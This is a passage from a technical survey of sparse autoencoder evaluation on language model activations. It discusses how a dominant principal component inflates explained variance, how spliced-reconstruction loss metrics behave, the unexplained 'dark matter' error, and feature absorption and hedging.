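| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 58.1% |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest explained variance in the table but the worst content reconstruction. Pythia-70M ranks seventh on explained variance and has the best content reconstruction. In Heimersheim's clustering experiment, K-means explained 85.7% of the variance at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Most of that score may have come from one direction, since PC1 alone holds about 82% of the variance at that layer in Delisle and Tan's data.

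The SAEs had still learned a good deal outside PC1. In GPT-2, the next 64 principal components left 54% of the content unexplained, and the SAE left 14%. The gap was smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the components left 59% and the SAE left 32%.

The extra weight of first tokens in short passages shows up in one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M, which Delisle and Tan evaluated at three lengths:

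| Passage length | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Content unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33.0% | 88.1% | 17.8% |

Explained variance fell by almost ten points as the passages got longer, even though the SAE reconstructed the content slightly better. Delisle and Tan's main experiments used 128-token passages, which probably make PC1's share of the variance larger than it would be in the longer passages many SAE developers use.

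Dropping the first token fixes the problem only in some models. It lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%.

### Why the most important latents fail to recur

PC1 also distorts a common way of choosing which latents to study. Researchers set one latent at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, run the language model on the result, and rank latents by how much the prediction loss rises. In seven of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked latents were less likely than others to recur across training runs, although the model seems to depend on them most. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked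 latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose PC1 is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the SAE has to reconstruct $(10, 0, 0)$. One latent pointing along PC1 could do it with a value of 10. So could two latents with decoder directions

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (0.5,\ 0.87,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0.5,\ -0.87,\ 0),$$

each with a value of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. An SAE trained from another seed could use $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$. Every direction in the first pair has a cosine of only 0.25 with every direction in the second, so none of them counts as a match. All three solutions have zero error, and TopK with $k \geq 2$ has no reason to favour one over the others. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions exist when the data contain nothing but PC1. The proof doesn't show which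 solution training will reach on real activations.

Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest that it usually reaches a solution of the second kind. They sorted latents by the squared cosine between decoder direction and PC1. Latents with values below about 0.01 recurred at the dictionary's normal rate. Each model had 38 to 106 latents with intermediate values, which they call tiles, and at most 2.6% of these recurred. A latent that pointed mostly along PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.6) recurred in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries had none. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had a squared cosine with PC1 of at least 0.01.

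The same example shows why tiles rank as important. If we delete $\mathbf{d}_2$, the reconstruction becomes $(5, 8.7, 0)$. The squared error is 100, as large as if the SAE had lost PC1, and three quarters of it lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan checked this by deleting only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. This reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which suggests that latents rank highly because they cancel each other's contributions outside PC1.

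The apparent strength of the effect depends on how you delete a latent and which tokens you include in the loss. When Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero value with another non-zero value of the same latent, instead of with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so zeroing doesn't fully explain the problem. Leaving the first position out of the loss used for ranking raised GPT-2's rate from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

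### What an L1 penalty changes

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in the example. With decoder directions of length one, the penalty is 10 for the single aligned latent and 20 for either pair. In general, the latent values must sum to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, and they equal that length only if every active latent's decoder direction points the same way as the vector.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At the strongest setting they tried, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and content FVU stayed at 13.9%. In a comparison of SAE types across eight models, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had top-50 recurrence rates of 95–100% in every model. TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had lower recurrence rates in the top 50 than across the whole dictionary in every model where PC1 held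 at least 93% of the variance.

With the penalty, the number of latents with intermediate alignment (0.01 to 0.3) rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, although the example suggests that one aligned latent should have replaced the tiles. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred across runs, up from 3%. The penalty therefore made different runs learn similar sets of latents without reducing the set to one.

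Starting GPT-2 training with one latent aligned with PC1 cut the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the top-50 rate to 68%, but it also raised content FVU from 14.9% to 16.5% and reduced the median number of live latents from 2,864 to 2,106. A moderate L1 penalty was harmless on Pythia-1.4B, but one a hundred times stronger brought L0 down to 8 and left 54% of the content unexplained. L1 also causes the shrinkage described earlier.

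### Released dictionaries

The ratio of content FVU to total FVU shows how much total FVU understates the error on content. Among public SAEs, Delisle and Tan found median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope (Google's SAEs for Gemma 2), Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3. One of its layer 7 SAEs explains 93.9% of the total variance but leaves 13% of the content variance unexplained. The median was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, which covers Qwen3-8B.

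Much of this variation comes from how extreme tokens are handled. Gemma Scope excludes the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out special tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance from 77% to 15%. Some layers can still be affected when the median ratio is near 1. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio was 1.56, and one SAE there left 18% of the total variance but 27% of the content unexplained. OpenAI's SAEs use the per-token rescaling described earlier. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

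The very large Qwen Scope ratio mostly reflects failure on a few tokens with extreme activation norms, a kind the developers filtered out before training. They did not publish the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. Without the filter, one SAE at layer 7 had a content error 178 times as large as it would have had by always predicting the mean. With the filter, it left 25% of the variance unexplained. At layer 30, the loosest cutoff removed nothing and the ratio stayed near 4, so anyone who filters should check how many tokens the cutoff removes.

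Filtering extreme tokens out of training hurts reconstruction if the SAE will later run on every token. A GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained without extreme tokens did slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens, but its total squared error on all tokens was 3.5 times the variance.

### Three remedies and what they cost

An evaluator can do the first two of these with an existing SAE. The third requires training a new one.

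1. Report content FVU next to explained variance. Estimate the mean and PC1 from a sample of activations, remove the PC1 component from both the errors and the centred activations, and divide one sum of squares by the other. Give PC1's share, the passage length and any excluded tokens as well.
2. Before ranking latents by importance, exclude those whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1.
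3. Train with PC1 removed. Subtract the mean and the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to its output before passing it to the language model. Delisle and Tan call this a bypass.

Excluding aligned latents removed 0.7–3.9% of the live latents in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. The new top latents were also more useful for editing behaviour. On Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan picked five latents from the top 50 and copied their values between sentences to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". This worked 32% of the time after the exclusion, but never with latents from the original ranking. The cutoff is a little low for small models. In 512 dimensions, about 2.4% of random directions have a squared cosine above 0.01 with any given direction, so some of the excluded latents will be unrelated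 to PC1.

In the models with the problem, the bypass raised the top-50 rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It lowered content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. Part of the gain comes from the PC1 coefficient, an extra number per token that the SAE doesn't have to encode. When Delisle and Tan cut $k$ to 63 to compensate, 68–80% of the improvement remained in three models and over 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing one component seems to be enough. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the top-50 rate from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave rates between 74% and 90%.

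The bypass copies PC1 from the input, so the SAE no longer explains that part of the activation, even though the language model depends on it. Replacing every token's PC1 coefficient with the overall average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate average for each token position did almost no damage, which suggests that PC1 mostly encodes position in those models.

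Some models don't need these corrections. In the Gemma-2 models, where PC1's share is lowest, the most important latents already recurred more often than the rest, and the bypass changed their rates by only a few points. The same was true at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without any correction.

The bypass has a mixed effect on interpretability. Delisle and Tan computed auto-interpretability scores for the 100 most important latents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores rose on GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but the size of the gain depended heavily on which model wrote the descriptions. GPT-2 went from 0.47 to 0.73 with one and from 0.67 to 0.72 with the other. Scores fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B. Llama's score probably fell because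 its tiles fire almost only on the start-of-text token, which is easy to describe, so the bypass removes some of the highest-scoring latents.

Sparse probing accuracy, averaged over four text-classification tasks with 20 latents per classifier, changed by less than one percentage point in every model. PC1 adds little on these tasks, since classifiers that used the full activation did equally well with and without PC1.

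## Testing the reconstruction inside the language model

Even with PC1 removed, explained variance doesn't reflect how the language model uses each direction. The later layers depend heavily on some directions and not on others, so two errors of the same length can affect the model's predictions by very different amounts. The usual check is to replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the predictions get.

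### Equal error, unequal effect

Suppose a model chooses between two possible next tokens, and the gap between their logits is twice the first coordinate of a two-number activation. At $\mathbf{x} = (0, 1)$ the gap is zero, so each token has a probability of 50%. The SAE reconstructions $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 1.5)$ both have a squared error of 0.25, but the first moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%, while the second leaves them at 50%.

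There is a general version for small errors. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the error, $\mathbf{p}$ the model's probabilities for the next token, and $J$ the matrix of slopes that relate each token's score to each coordinate of the activation. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions move (defined below), is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{e}^\top F\,\mathbf{e}, \qquad F = J^\top\left(\text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top\right)J .$$

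The squared error, $\mathbf{e}^\top\mathbf{e}$, is proportional to the approximation only if the model is equally sensitive to errors in every direction. In the example, $F$ has a 1 for the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. For the harmful error, the approximation gives 0.125, and the exact value is 0.120.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives an example of two SAEs with the same squared error and L0. Two tokens have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both SAEs use those two vectors as decoder directions. One SAE makes the first token's latent 50% too large, and the other does this to the second token's latent. Deshpande then fits a linear readout to each set of activations by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The readout should output 1 on a chosen token and 0 on the other. With the original activations, it reaches only 0.50 on the chosen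 token because of the penalty.

| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of $(1, 0)$ | $(1.5,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Reconstruction of $(0, 1)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 1.5)$ |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 |
| Readout for token 1 (originally 0.50) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Readout for token 2 (originally 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each SAE preserves one readout exactly and distorts the other. The same asymmetry applies to the language model's later layers, although they keep their old weights, whereas Deshpande refits the readout for every reconstruction. A layer that reads only the first coordinate of the first token gets 1.5 from one SAE and the correct value from the other.

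Trained SAEs with similar squared error can also differ in how much they distort readouts. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for distorted readouts to one SAE in each pair. The penalty reduced distortion on held-out activations by 10.6–11.4%, while squared error and L0 hardly changed.

### Splicing in the reconstruction

The test has three steps:

1. Run the language model on held-out text and record its probabilities for each next token.
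2. Run it again on the same text, but replace every activation at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction. The later layers run unchanged.
3. Compare the two sets of predictions.

The comparison usually takes one of two forms. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p(\text{actual next token})$, and the splice loss is the amount by which it rises:

$$\text{splice loss} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}} .$$

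KL divergence compares the original probabilities $p$ with the spliced probabilities $q$ over the whole vocabulary, then averages over tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

Splicing in the original activation unchanged is a check to run before trusting either number. Deshpande did this and got the model's outputs back exactly. The check would expose a mistake such as forgetting to undo a rescaling.

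The two measures can differ because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the spliced model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. If the original model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, splice loss would equal KL divergence on average over many tokens. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so splice loss can even be negative.

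*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that splicing in its SAE lowers cross-entropy. At 64 active latents, however, the SAE's KL divergence is about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE, and its normalised squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the TopK SAE. The paper attributes the lower cross-entropy to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token. That might make it a useful predictor, but an SAE used to explain the original model also needs to reproduce the model's mistakes, so the higher KL divergence counts against it for that purpose.

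Squared error can still be a good guide to splice loss and KL divergence within one family of SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that it had a clean power-law relationship with both when they changed only the width of their TopK SAEs. But at the same squared error on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs had a lower splice loss than SAEs with other activation functions. The power-law relationship also no longer held when they changed $k$ after training.

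Comparisons of splice loss across layers are less reliable. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) found that the later layers of Llama-3-8B amplified reconstruction errors less than the early and middle layers did. The differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2 small. A low splice loss near the end of a model may therefore partly reflect the SAE's position.

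### Loss recovered and its reference point

A splice loss of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it to a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{reference}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}} .$$

The reference is the loss after removing the activation, usually by setting it to zero (zero ablation). *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses zero ablation. If the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.2, and the zero-ablation loss is 12.0, the score is $1 - 0.2/9.0$, or 97.8%. If the reference instead replaces every activation with the mean and has a loss of 7.0, the same SAE scores $1 - 0.2/4.0$, or 95%.

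Zeroing the residual stream makes the denominator very large because it deletes everything the earlier layers have added. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so a reference loss of 12.0 is worse than guessing uniformly. With that reference, an SAE could raise the loss from 3.0 to 3.9 and still score 90%.

Mean ablation is a better reference than zero ablation because replacing activations with their mean also gives an explained variance of zero. It is worth checking the code, because a function named for zero ablation actually performs mean ablation if it subtracts the mean before setting the activations to zero and adds it back afterwards.

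*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses zero ablation as the baseline for both a loss score and a KL score. The KL score is one minus the ratio of the spliced KL divergence to the zero-ablation KL divergence, and it is inflated in the same way. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's test is similarly easy to pass. They use the spliced model to calculate an upper bound on the original model's loss, and count the bound as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess.

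Gao and colleagues propose converting the spliced loss into pretraining compute. You fit a curve of loss against compute for language models trained in the same way, find the compute at which the curve reaches the spliced loss, and divide that by the compute used to train the original model. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but the spliced loss corresponds to only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

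The numbers above show why the two scales look so different. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a made-up but plausible curve. A rise from 3.0 to 3.2 then corresponds to

$$\left(\frac{3.2}{3.0}\right)^{-1/0.05} \approx 28\%$$

of the original compute. A better SAE with a spliced loss of 3.1 would be at 52%, while its loss recovered would rise only from 97.8% to 98.9%. The drawback is that the result depends on the fitted curve, and few people outside the large laboratories have a suitable family of models to fit one. Anyone can report the original, spliced and reference losses, which let readers calculate whichever percentage they prefer.

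### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than their size suggests. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. The SAE errors raised loss and KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap, and the gap persisted when he replaced only one token's activation in each passage. Gurnee called the errors pathological because lowering squared error might not make an SAE more faithful to the model.

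However, an SAE's errors can look worse than random errors of the same length even if nothing is unusual about them. A random error of length $\epsilon$ in $n$ dimensions has an expected KL divergence of about $\epsilon^2\,\text{tr}(F)/2n$, which averages the model's sensitivity over all directions, including the many along which activations barely vary. An SAE's errors are more likely to lie along directions in which activations do vary. If the model is also more sensitive in those directions, SAE errors will produce a larger KL divergence than random ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this objection. It found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards activations the model had produced than to changes in random directions.

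Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's test with two fairer baselines. One was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and the other was the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. They scaled both to the length of the SAE's error. They avoided the simpler choice of moving from the current activation towards another one because this partly subtracts the current activation, which does extra damage.

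Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the gap against uniformly random directions, but it mostly disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with various L0 values produced nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched noise. The result varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. SAE errors therefore don't seem especially harmful, but a good reconstruction would do better than covariance-matched noise by putting its errors where the model is least sensitive.

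End-to-end SAEs include the KL divergence in their training loss. They generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations further along the direction of these SAEs' errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at the same layer are about 82 apart on average.

### What the error contains

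If an SAE's dictionary lacks a feature, part of the SAE's error should be predictable from the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose the missing feature has unit direction $\mathbf{f}$ and is nearly perpendicular to the other active features. Its coefficient is then about $\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so the error includes $(\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{f}$, which is linear in $\mathbf{x}$. A linear regression from activations to errors can predict this part.

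Engels, Smith and Tegmark ran this regression in *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, where "dark matter" means the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vectors, and less for wider SAEs and higher L0. A separate regression predicted 70–95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. If shrinkage caused the linearly predictable error, that error would point the same way as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

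The nonlinear error is the part of the error that the regression doesn't predict. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of the error, the nonlinear error is about 15% of the total variance. At a fixed L0 in the middle layers of the Gemma models, this percentage of the total variance stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, so the gains from width came from a reduction in the linear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little.

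Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about five points lower on auto-interpretability. The nonlinear error is therefore less likely than the linear error to consist of features that a bigger dictionary would find. When they added each part back to the reconstruction and spliced in the result, both reduced the splice loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise either.

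Inference-time optimisation, the search for better latent values described earlier, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% at the same L0 but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

O'Neill and colleagues applied the same analysis to newer SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. Their SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2 explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's and scored higher on loss recovered. On Gemma-2-9B, less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that linear error largely comes from missing features, since a dictionary devoted to medical text has room for more medical features. The comparison favours the specialised SAEs because Gemma Scope's training text was general. O'Neill and colleagues also trained on 49 million of their dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, leaving little unseen text from it for evaluation.

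Nobody has established where the nonlinear error comes from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, lists several candidates, including a dense component of the activations that no sparse code would capture, curved structure that needs many directions to approximate, and imperfect training. It also warns that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities. A forum post titled *what is the functional role of sae errors* suggests that errors may hold partly computed features that the model finishes computing in later layers. In a Gemma-2-2B circuit for subject–verb agreement, removing the SAE errors destroyed performance, and restoring a small group of SAE latents from later layers fully recovered it. A more direct test of this explanation stalled during training.

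### Latents that the test cannot tell apart

The later layers receive only the sum $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\mathbf{d}_i$. Two dictionaries that produce the same sum have the same splice loss and KL divergence, even if the terms differ. The pairs of latents tilted around PC1 in the earlier example produce the same sum, so no splice test could show which pair is closer to the model's features.

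Averaging over ordinary text also hides rare failures. If an SAE misses a feature that is active on one token in 100,000, and each miss adds 2 units of loss, the splice loss rises by only 0.00002. Deshpande found a larger effect of this sort on a specific task. With the readout penalty, the GPT-2 SAEs had 1–3% lower KL divergence on web text than their partners. But in the three pairs, their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary".

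Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their test does not cover the interpretability of individual latents. Improving the splice result doesn't necessarily improve the latents. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along single decoder directions and found that latents from end-to-end SAEs, whose training targets the model's output, affected that output no more than latents from ordinary SAEs did. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose decoder directions stayed close to random values could match fully trained ReLU SAEs on both splice measures.

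## Why a dictionary with wrong features can reconstruct better

An SAE can reach high explained variance and low splice loss with the wrong dictionary. Under some common training conditions, the correct dictionary scores lower than an incorrect one, so training moves away from it. An example with two features is enough to show how this happens.

### A worked example

Let features 1 and 2 have the perpendicular directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with a value of 1 when active. Half of all inputs are empty, 30% contain feature 1 alone, and 20% contain both. Feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, just as the name "Lily" never occurs without a female name occurring. The activations are therefore $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with mean $(0.5,\ 0.2)$ and total variance

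$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.41 .$$

Suppose an SAE has two latents and no bias, and only one latent may fire on each input. With the true directions as its dictionary, it reconstructs the first two kinds of input perfectly. On $(1,1)$ it can output $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and the squared error is 1 either way. The average error is 0.2, so the true dictionary explains $1 - 0.2/0.41$, or 51% of the variance.

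If the second decoder direction is instead $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, the mixture of both features, its latent fires on $(1,1)$ with a value of 1.41 and the output is exact. The first latent still reconstructs $(1,0)$, so the SAE explains 100% of the variance even though it has no latent for feature 2 alone. If latent values can't be negative, adding a bias to the true dictionary narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The best bias adds 0.29 of feature 1 to every output, which raises the true dictionary's explained variance to 65%.

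The table adds some variations on the example.

| Decoder directions | Latents allowed to fire at once | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 51% | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 100% | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 100% | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) only | 1 | 51% | 0.5 |
| (0.89, 0.45) only | 1 | 76% | 0.5 |

### Absorption

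If two latents may fire at once, both two-latent dictionaries reconstruct perfectly and so have the same explained variance. A sparsity penalty favors the mixed dictionary over the true one, whether it penalizes L0 (0.5 versus 0.7) or L1, the sum of the latent values (0.58 versus 0.70 on average).

A plain ReLU encoder can produce the mixed code. If the first latent has encoder direction $(1, -1)$ and the second has $(0,\ 1.41)$, they output 1 and 0 when only feature 1 is present, and 0 and 1.41 when both features are present. The first latent's decoder direction matches feature 1 exactly, but the latent outputs 0 on 40% of the inputs that contain feature 1.

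This is absorption, as in the earlier "Lily" example. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains that the general latent's encoder switches off when the specific feature is present, and the specific latent's decoder writes the general direction as well as its own. Absorption requires one feature to imply another, and it gets worse as SAEs get wider. The general latent's decoder direction still matches the true feature, so finding absorption requires checking when latents fire.

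### Hedging

Now suppose that the SAE has room for only one latent. Pointing it along feature 1 explains 51% of the variance. If the direction tilts towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$, the average squared error becomes

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term comes from inputs with feature 1 alone, and for small angles it grows with the square of the angle. The second term comes from inputs with both features, and it falls in proportion to the angle. A small tilt therefore lowers the error if the two features ever occur together. The error is lowest at about 27 degrees, where the decoder direction is $(0.89,\ 0.45)$ and explained variance is 76%.

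Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. Unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction error, and it gets worse as SAEs get narrower. It also needs only a correlation between features, with no hierarchy. They trained one-latent SAEs on two features and varied how the features occurred together:

- When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent mixed in some of feature 2, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help.
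- When feature 2 was merely more likely in the presence of feature 1, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing, because a mixed latent would also fire on feature 2 alone.
- When feature 2 was less likely in the presence of feature 1, the latent learned a negative amount of feature 2. The penalty did not help here either, since a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.
- When the features were independent, the latent learned feature 1 cleanly, but the decoder bias learned feature 2 with a size of 0.2, which was how often feature 2 fired.

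An SAE for a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging is likely. To look for it in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both the extended and the original version on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference expected along random directions. The result was above zero for every width from 128 to 65,536 latents and far larger at 4,096 or below. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets, and the old latent that lost the most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

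This test assumes that absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged, as it does in the toy model. If absorption changes that direction in real SAEs, it could cause some of the measured movement.

Reducing either absorption or hedging can increase the other. The nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption, but each inner level acts as a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, the two errors nearly canceled when the inner level's loss had a weight of 0.25. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level at about 0.75 times the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE. Chanin and colleagues also found cases where no single weight could balance the two errors.

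### When too few latents may fire

A wide SAE has the same problem if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove this for two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. The SAE has no bias, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected squared error mixes them. They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of this error, so an SAE that started with the correct dictionary would move away from it during training.

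They tested this with five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They started another SAE from the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK sets the average L0 over a batch. Four of its latents then picked up part of the fifth feature, with the same sign as that feature's correlation with the others. Without correlation there was no mixing, although the theorem would predict some. This is probably because these SAEs have a bias, which the theorem leaves out and which can already supply a feature's average value.

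A larger model had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. When only five latents could fire, the trained SAE's wrong dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the true dictionary's 4.88. The trained SAE reconstructed better at every plotted L0 below 11, so anyone using a sparsity–fidelity curve to choose a method in this range would reject an SAE with the true dictionary.

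On synthetic data, you can easily check for this by scoring the true dictionary at the same L0 as the trained SAEs and adding it to the plot. Where a trained SAE has a lower error than the true dictionary, lower error no longer indicates better features.

An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but less of it. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

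For real models, the evidence is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested them on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the decoder directions also became more similar to one another, a possible sign of mixing. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. However, the best L0 for probing a set of labelled concepts may not be the best for the model's features in general.

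There may also be no single correct L0. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with only 25 latents did best at an L0 near 7.6 instead of 11, because it could represent only half of the features. In Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others still too rarely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cites Chanin's 2026 finding that the decoder directions and the firing patterns matched the truth best at different L0 values.

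These arguments concern the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data in which some features occurred only with others, as in the worked example. None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features in the way the theory predicts. They reconstructed almost perfectly, which is not surprising given that about ten times too many latents fired, but the median cosine between a latent and its nearest true feature was only 0.5–0.7. The runs covered just ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, but they show that an SAE can fail in ways that the two-feature theory doesn't describe.

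### Frequent features dominate the score

Explained variance also favours frequent features, even if the features are independent and L0 is right. A feature with a direction of length one that takes the value $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens contributes

$$a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

to the total variance. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens with a value of 1 contributes 0.09. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 contributes only 0.001, even with a value of 10. Missing the rare feature therefore costs about a ninetieth as much as missing the common one. An SAE with a limited number of latents reduces its error most by using them on frequent and strong features, whatever their importance to the person studying the model.

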